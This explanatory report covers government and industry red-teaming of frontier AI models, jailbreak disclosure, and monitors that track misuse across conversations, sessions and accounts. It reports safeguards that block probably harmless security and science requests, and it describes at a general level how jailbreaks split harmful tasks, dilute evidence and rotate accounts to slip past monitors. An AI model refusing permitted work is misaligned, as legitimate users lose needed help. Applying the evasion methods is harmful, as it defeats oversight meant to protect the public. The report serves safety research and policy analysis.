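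On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. NIST expected the agreements to support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. It did not say who would act if a test revealed a serious danger and the developer failed to fix it.

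Test findings could have passed within the Commerce Department from CAISI, which tested models, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. When the department renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, it said CAISI would collaborate regularly with the department's other bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union relied more on law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate dangerous capabilities, do adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and its risks. As Hurel and colleagues explain, they also promise independent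 evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", although nobody has settled what counts as sufficient.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly as harm or loss of control that has already occurred, so a jailbreak that a red team finds before anyone misuses it would usually not qualify.

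| Channel | Legal force | What a government received | Provision for a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | Voluntary | General information about risks | None |
| UK AISI's tests, from 2023 | Voluntary | Its own test results | Advice to the developer |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Legal duty | Developers' red-team results | None in section 4.2 |
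| US testing agreements, from August 2024 | Voluntary | Its own test results | Advice to the developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, from August 2025 | Legal duty; signing the Code is optional | Model reports and serious incidents | The Commission can seek restriction or recall of a model |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Legal duty | Incidents and risk summaries | The state may pass incident reports to other authorities |

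The European provision went furthest. If its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, and can also request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission's enforcement powers over these models were not due to begin until August 2026.

### A cycle of joint testing, May to September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the longest testing cycle. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

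The work began in May, when OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. During some tests, OpenAI switched off particular protections so the team could examine the others separately.

The British team, which combined red-teamers with biosecurity specialists, then looked for universal jailbreaks. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed some of the product's engineering and some of the ways it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further.

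Testing started again after each round of repairs. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Such a test can show whether a repair stops known attacks, but it is less informative about new ones.

OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI inferred that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. A real attacker might also spread the work across several accounts.

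CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to a much quicker fix. CAISI found two new security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but after further analysis it developed an attack that worked about half the time. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

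*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks, before and after release. One universal jailbreak evaded the standard detection methods. A patch might have stopped that one attack and left similar ones working, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. Government testers had also recently produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards at the time of publication.

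Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers find more complex flaws. It had shown testers the scores its classifiers gave their attempts and supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. An unprotected model shows what the system can answer when it does not refuse, so testers can judge how much of that a jailbreak recovers. But the same access makes it harder to tell how easily an ordinary attacker would find a flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find.

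Most of the public detail came from OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's short statement and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts. Neither company published success rates from before and after its repairs, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvements were. The posts are good evidence that joint testing found real flaws and prompted repairs, but weaker evidence of how well the repaired systems would resist a new attack. Some specialists were already asking whether governments and AI companies were giving technical safeguards less priority, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

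Voluntary publication can also stop without a change in the law. The US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

The ChatGPT Agent case followed the usual order for software, with a private report, a fix and then publication. Many jailbreaks fit that order less well, partly because they may have no complete fix. A software vendor can often correct the faulty code so that a particular attack stops working, but a language model's refusals and its classifiers' judgements come from training, so a fix may only make an attack less likely to succeed.

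A weakness that users can exploit through a series of permitted questions is even harder to fix, because the developer may want the model to answer each question. Glukhov and colleagues' theory implies that limiting the total harmful information a model leaks can make it less useful to honest users. In software, an embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but when a fix is only partial, someone has to decide how much improvement is enough to end the embargo.

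Developers may also struggle to confirm a report. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, a developer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and might wrongly reject the report. The tester therefore needs to supply the number of attempts and the model version along with the attack.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, since developers train them in similar ways. When a software flaw affects several vendors, a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can notify all of them under one embargo. CAISI and UK AISI could do some of this for AI models because each works with more than one developer. But it is unclear from NIST's announcements whether CAISI may warn one company about a weakness it found in another's model.

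Jones and colleagues' pairing of Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B worked without bypassing Claude's safeguards. Any coordinator would find such a case difficult to handle. A tester who reported it to Anthropic could not have pointed to a failure of Claude's safeguards, and Meta, which developed Llama, could not have fixed the copies already in circulation.

Publishing the details may be hazardous as well. After a software vendor issues a complete fix, users who install it are safe from that attack even if the method is public. A published jailbreak, however, may still work some of the time on the repaired model, and more often on models whose developers have not responded. Any answers the tester includes as proof may themselves be dangerous. Testers can reduce these risks by publishing counts and outcomes without the method, but this makes it harder for other researchers to check the finding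 or build defences against the attack.

### Standard reports and legal protection for testers

CAISI and UK AISI tested models by invitation, but independent researchers often work as ordinary customers, under terms of service that may forbid the requests red teaming requires. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that such terms discourage useful research because testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

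Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two kinds of protection to people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. The group also suggested giving independent reviewers a part in deciding whom to protect, because developers might favour friendly researchers if they made the choice alone.

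OpenAI turned off account bans in its work with UK AISI to make testing more efficient, which supports the case for protecting researchers' accounts. Researchers without such an arrangement have to work around the enforcement system, which will interrupt legitimate tests more often as it gets better at detecting attacks.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues, including software-security and legal specialists, called for standard flaw reports to help developers reproduce findings and decide which to deal with first. They also wanted companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to protect the people who submit them. For flaws that may affect several companies, they proposed shared infrastructure to distribute each report to all who need it.

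Promises not to sue testers and shared collections of flaw reports both call for caution. A company's promise binds only that company and does not prevent a prosecution. An attacker could claim to be a tester, and the developer may see the same requests from both. A shared collection of flaw reports would be a valuable target for theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of a June 2026 US executive order, identifies a similar risk in federal systems that hold sensitive details about models.

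These are good reasons to vet testers, set rules for their work and limit who can read the reports. They are weaker reasons to offer testers no protection, because the lack of it may keep careful researchers waiting for permission but won't stop attackers.

### What each level of access puts at risk

A tester with deep access might also steal, damage or accidentally expose part of the model. Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks with input from 39 experts. Their project, which Google supported, covered only closed models and non-government testers.

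Testers can have one of three levels of access to a model, labelled AL1 to AL3. With AL1, or black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers but cannot see the model's internal workings. AL2, or grey-box access, adds partial information, such as the probabilities behind the model's word choices, and may allow some further training. AL3, or white-box access, includes the model's parameters, training data and detailed development records.

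Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how far each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it contributes substantially, and "low" that its contribution is limited or indirect. Some of the ratings are:

| Access given to the tester | Level | Theft of the model | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
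|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | AL1–AL2 | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Not rated | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Not rated | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because it could let someone tamper directly with the model's behaviour. They also rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high, so a red team's findings need protection even if the team had no access to the model's internals.

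The high rating for jailbreaks in the first row of the matrix reflects what that kind of access could make possible, including what the public can already do. Giving a vetted tester this access adds little danger, because any customer of a public model can send it requests.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators, but one involved a similar group. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its parameters, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

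A tester needs only AL1 access to find out whether a model will comply with a harmful request over several turns of conversation. A tester with deeper access, including a version of the model without safeguards, can also check whether a poor answer came from a safeguard or from missing knowledge.

To manage the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend access that expires automatically, time-limited red-teaming and agreed disclosure procedures. They also propose safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research, and contracts that require testers to tell the developer about dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours. A developer could therefore adopt both stricter security and Longpre's legal protections. But the contracts would bind only the tester and the developer, and the proposals don't specify when either should inform a government.

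## Safeguards and tests that cover whole conversations, 2025 to May 2026

The classifiers that CAISI and UK AISI attacked in 2025 began as separate filters for the user's message and the model's answer. Over the next year, Anthropic replaced them with a check on the whole exchange, and researchers built monitors that add up evidence over a conversation or over everything a user has asked. A wider check can stop attacks that a narrower one misses, but it needs more records and can raise more false alarms. Work on such monitors continued after May 2026, with a comparison of 17 set-ups in October. In November 2025 and May 2026, the networking company Cisco published measurements of how much more often models gave disallowed answers when the attacker had several turns.

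### Separate filters for questions and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, translated and reworded them, added machine-generated attacks, and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

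The input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers. The output classifier runs after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. It estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best participant got six across all the reports they submitted. Sharma and colleagues thought the highest-scoring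 reports had mostly exploited the automated grader.

This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The better-known figures come from a later, much lighter version that covered only chemical weapons. In the paper, it was tested only with automated attacks, not the thousands of hours of human attacks used on the prototype. The automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

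In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking the newer method, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak. The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. A grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its live service, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers.

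Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial protection would hinder a project with many steps. The best red-teamer had got six detailed answers out of ten, so they assumed a 60% chance of getting one at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offered this only as an illustration, since it holds only if the steps are independent and equally hard. Someone who could fill a gap from a textbook or another model would have a better chance of completing the process.

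### Reading the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in having two filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could get past them by scattering a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, or by having the model word its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the question. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that weakened the model less.

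Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the user's message first, then rescores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. The context matters because an answer that looks harmless by itself can look harmful next to the question that prompted it.

Running a fairly large classifier over every answer increased the computation the safeguards needed by half, so Anthropic added a screening step. A smaller classifier checks all traffic and sends the suspicious part, about 10%, to the larger one. This step can tolerate many false alarms because it passes cases on instead of refusing them. The final version screens with a probe, which reuses the model's internal activity and so needs almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines both scores. Cunningham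 and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, which makes the pair stronger than two classifiers of the same kind.

Paid red-teamers tested each design with eight prohibited questions. A flaw counted as "high-risk" if an attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on real traffic |
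|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with screening | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, testers would have expected about four flaws in 226,000 attempts, and they would have found two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer designs together give stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 flaws in roughly 993,000 attempts, compared with the older design's 13 in 695,000. But the questions and the payments changed between rounds, and the older design guarded a different model.

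Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The version immediately before it had also survived the bounty programme, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean bounty result is therefore weaker evidence than one might assume from the number of hours.

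Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%. False refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%, in a like-for-like comparison that uses Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement of the older design. The company's figure of 87% instead compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which used a different model, a different set of rules and a small sample.

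An average over all users also doesn't show whose requests are refused. The 2025 classifiers had a more noticeable effect on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. As Glukhov and colleagues' theory predicts, the burden falls on people whose legitimate questions are closest to the prohibited ones. Anthropic later accepted far more refusals of legitimate questions when it enlarged the safety margin for Fable 5.

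One rough measure of progress across the industry is how long UK AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. That is a real gain against casual attackers, but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Seven hours of expert work is also a modest obstacle for a well-funded group, particularly if others can reuse the jailbreak.

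### Adding up risk over a conversation

An exchange classifier uses the conversation as context but classifies only the current exchange as harmful or not. A cumulative monitor assesses the conversation so far and updates that assessment as the conversation continues.

A useful monitor has to distinguish a conversation that is building towards something harmful from one that is merely long, so it can't simply add up the messages' suspicion scores. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 8 or more out of 10. Five messages scoring 4 each would all pass, but their total of 20 might trigger an alarm in a monitor that adds scores. A chemistry student who sends fifty messages scoring 1 each would reach 50 and trigger the same alarm.

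In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen and Kumar (2026) train a small model that keeps a compact internal state and updates it with each message. They report an F1 score of 0.84 for detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, against 0.67 for two widely used open filters that treat each message separately. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The monitor adds less than 20 milliseconds of delay on an inexpensive chip, so speed is not a major obstacle to checking whole conversations.

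*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, June 2026) describes a detector that keeps more of the detail. It summarises each turn separately, then uses a second component to compare the summaries and go back to the original wording where needed. On 14,038 conversations it reached an F1 of 0.94, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model given the same task, and it produced half as many false positives. Both teams work for companies, Highflame and the security firm Zscaler. They used different test sets, so the scores of 0.94 and 0.84 do not show which detector is better.

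*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), published in July, proposes a record that a person could inspect more easily. The record tracks how far the topic has drifted, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals have softened. The paper also recommends measuring how soon a monitor raises an alarm, which an F1 score doesn't measure. Under F1, an alarm on the last message counts as a success, although the user has all the answers by then.

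In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) presented a test, published in October, that focuses on when a monitor raises an alarm. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some, a user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests. In each harmful transcript, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the user's overall goal. In their worked example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would come too late.

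They compared 17 monitor set-ups, including some that reread everything so far at every step. The best did very well on split-up tasks, with an AUC of 0.95. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm inside the window, so a monitor can be good at recognising a bad conversation once it is over and still be of little use for stopping one. The same model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real transcripts may be harder or easier to monitor.

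Giving a monitor more text does not necessarily help. Pramod and colleagues cite one study in which monitors often did better when they received less of the record. In another study, an agent spread a hidden task over many small pieces of work. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked suspicious signs as they built up.

### Remembering a user across sessions

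A user can escape any of these monitors by opening a new conversation. To prevent this, a developer has to keep a record for each user.

For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) generated new questions because the models they tried answered nearly everything in the standard set of hazardous questions. From 4,800 candidates, they kept the fifty biology questions that weak models got wrong, capable unguarded models agreed on and a well-guarded model refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split the questions up for GPT-5 and combined its replies, 50.6% of the answers were correct. Part of that rise comes from guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice and a refusal scores zero, but the weak model did little better than chance without help.

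The pieces were hard to recognise individually. Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on them and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, where 0.50 is chance. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers then moved from classifying prompts to classifying users. Keeping only a user's most recent prompts worked when many of them were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of the record by sending harmless ones. The researchers instead used a buffer that holds up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history. With each new prompt, a language model reads the buffer and judges whether the user is probably misusing the service. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model as the judge and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. The larger model's greater gain suggests that much of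 the difficulty lies in working out what the prompts have in common. Users who mixed in enough harmless prompts could still increase false alarms considerably.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar dilution problem when a model reads a user's complete log. The tests included 12 attacks that were undetectable from any single session. Reading the whole log of 20 to 40 sessions revealed 5 of them, but it missed 6 other attacks that a session-by-session check had caught, because a few odd sessions looked unimportant among so many ordinary ones. Each check caught attacks that the other missed, which is a good reason to run both.

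*Magnet* (2026), published in August, deals with dilution by recording what a user has obtained and ignoring how much else they did. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. A model then marks which of them each session supplied, as a row of ones and zeros, and the system combines the rows:

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *vₙ*

Here *vⱼ* is the row for session *j*, and the symbol ∨ means that a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. If an attack has five components and three sessions yield 10000, 00100 and 10001, the total is 10101, or three of the five components. Repeated components and harmless sessions don't change the total. A reviewer can easily check the result because it shows which components were obtained and which are missing. This comes close to tracking the set of pieces in Glukhov and colleagues' formula, and the experts supply the knowledge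 of how those pieces fit together.

The method covers only attacks the experts thought of. Because the total can never fall, a professional may collect most of the components over years of legitimate work in the field.

An attacker can also use several accounts. Anthropic reported such an operation in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. The company pieced the evidence together afterwards from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to connect such evidence while an attack was still under way. Their test attack divided cybersecurity tasks among accounts, and a standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

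Their own monitor first gives each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model checks whether the most relevant ones belong to one operation. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

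In simulated traffic, this caught the split-up attacks about 30% earlier, before they reached the most harmful stages. A red team with full knowledge of the design attacked it for two months. The researchers then improved it and found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of them across accounts. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A real service would have far more, so the 30% is probably optimistic for a large provider.

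### False alarms, records and what happens elsewhere

False alarms are a serious problem because misuse is rare. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a million conversations would include 100 real attacks and could produce about 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic's final classifier refuses 0.05% of traffic, or 500 cases in a million, 200 times fewer. Research monitors can use a looser setting because their alarms go to a reviewer, but 100,000 reviews would add to the cost of monitoring.

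Wrongly labeling a user as malicious is also worse than wrongly refusing a message. The user can rephrase a refused message, but a malicious label may lose them their account, and if the system keeps past flags indefinitely, behaving normally afterward may not clear them.

User-level monitoring also raises privacy concerns because the monitor has to store people's questions. The buffer design stores the questions most likely to embarrass or incriminate the people who asked them. When a system groups requests across accounts, one user's conversation can affect whether the system flags another's. The stored records would also be valuable to a thief, and a court or government might demand them.

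Such monitors work only if the developer knows which requests come from the same person. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts. They suggest that developers use stronger identity or payment checks, perhaps drawing on the rules banks follow, to make disposable accounts harder to get. This would help, but all users would lose some anonymity so that the developer could track a few. Some legitimate users, such as a researcher with an unpublished finding, are among those with the most reason to want anonymity.

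A developer's records cannot show what a user does elsewhere. Someone can ask one company's model for one piece and a competitor's for the next, look up a third in a journal, and combine them using an open-weight model on their own computer. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-5, the attacker's own model combined the replies, so OpenAI's records would have contained only the separate questions. The same was true when Jones and colleagues paired Claude with Llama. Companies could pool their records, but this would worsen the privacy problem and still not show what users do on their own computers.

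### Cisco's paired tests

Cisco compared single prompts with conversations in two studies, and both found large differences for many models. The earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models. Each received 1,024 single prompts. An automated attacker then held 499 conversations, typically of five to ten turns, adapting its approach to the replies. On average, 13.11% of single prompts and 64.21% of conversations succeeded. Success rates for conversations ranged from 25.86% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2.

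Repeated tries could explain much of this. If tries were independent, ten attempts at each model's single-prompt success rate would succeed at least once between 48% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Four of the eight models scored below their ten-try figure and four scored above it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B most clearly exceeded its figure, reaching 86% compared with 74%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, served as both attacker and grader, and Cisco warns that its results may include false positives and negatives.

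*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) extended the comparison to 15 proprietary models, with 2,006 single prompts for each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table ranks nine of the models from lowest rate to highest. The last column gives the rate that five independent tries would produce.

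| Model | Single prompts | Rank | Multi-turn attacks | Rank | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 1 | 11.16% | 2 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 2 | 24.68% | 4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 3 | 23.50% | 3 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 4 | 73.35% | 8 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 5 | 43.47% | 7 | 75% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 6 | 7.89% | 1 | 88% |
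| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 7 | 88.30% | 9 | 88% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 8 | 28.87% | 5 | 99% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 9 | 30.85% | 6 | 99% |

The models rank very differently on single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, had one of the worst records on single prompts but the best of all 15 on multi-turn attacks. It was almost level with Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off on single prompts, but the two were 80 points apart on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 had one of the best single-prompt results, but nine of the 15 models did better over several turns, including its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. A buyer who compared these models only on single-prompt scores could easily choose one that is more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

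Switching on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved its multi-turn rate. Users of an application built on Grok would not normally know whether this mode is on.

Cisco's summary highlights GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, from 2.74% to 24.68%. Some of that increase may come from the attacker having more tries, rather than from the conversation itself. How much depends on the number of turns, and Conley and Chang do not state a limit. At a 2.74% success rate, five independent tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time, and ten would about 24% of the time. The 2025 study averaged five to ten turns. If the 2026 study did the same, extra tries might account for anything from half of GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate to nearly all of it.

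Cisco's 24.68% is a share of "attacks", and there were about 4.8 of these for each "conversation". Each attack seems to have been a whole dialogue, because the totals work out at about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model, close to the 96 harmful goals and five strategies of the 2025 study. If so, the number of tries matters when comparing 24.68% with 2.74%. If each attack were instead a single message within a conversation, the two figures could fairly be compared directly, and the effect of conversation would be very large.

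Amazon's results are the best evidence that Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn tests differed in more than the number of turns. Attacks on all three Nova models succeeded far less often over several turns than with single prompts, and extra tries cannot lower a success rate. Cisco took the single prompts from a bank it had deliberately stocked with prompts known to work, while the multi-turn attacks apparently pursued a much smaller set of goals. The attack strategies could also have suited some models better than others. The comparison therefore supports Cisco's main conclusion, that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to multi-turn results, but it does not isolate the effect of the conversation.

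The rates also do not measure dangerous capability. Conley and Chang counted an attack as a success if it met its objective, and the objectives included hate speech, profanity and getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. An 88% success rate across these objectives is little evidence of whether a model would help with a biological weapon, and no evidence of uplift. Cisco ran a separate test on biology later in 2026.

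Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. The 2025 study used the company's own testing product and recommended "professional AI security solutions". Cisco presents the 2026 findings as a reason to put protections outside the model, and says they inform its product AI Defense. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but outsiders cannot easily check them, because the 2025 prompts came from a proprietary database and the 2026 study reuses success labels from Cisco's own earlier grading.

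Both studies examined models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, so they do not test the conversation-level defences described above. Their results also become outdated quickly. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company suspended within weeks of the May study, was already newer than any Claude model that study tested.

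## Amazon's report and the suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline that Friday evening. In between, researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to get past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with an export control. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much danger this revealed, though neither denied that the prompts had worked. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders have had little evidence to judge by.

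### One model, two products

Anthropic had said since April that its Mythos class of models was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and some 40 US software companies that joined later.

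In June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while everyone else could buy Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the system notifies the user. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was diverting most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough.

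Many of the diverted requests are harmless, as Anthropic intended. It describes a range of cybersecurity requests that starts with clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of software exploits, followed by ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block both kinds. The safety margin comes next in the range and consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

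Anthropic's early data showed diversions in fewer than 5% of sessions, but specialists in security and biology would have encountered the safeguards far more often. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security workers joked online on launch day that they could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

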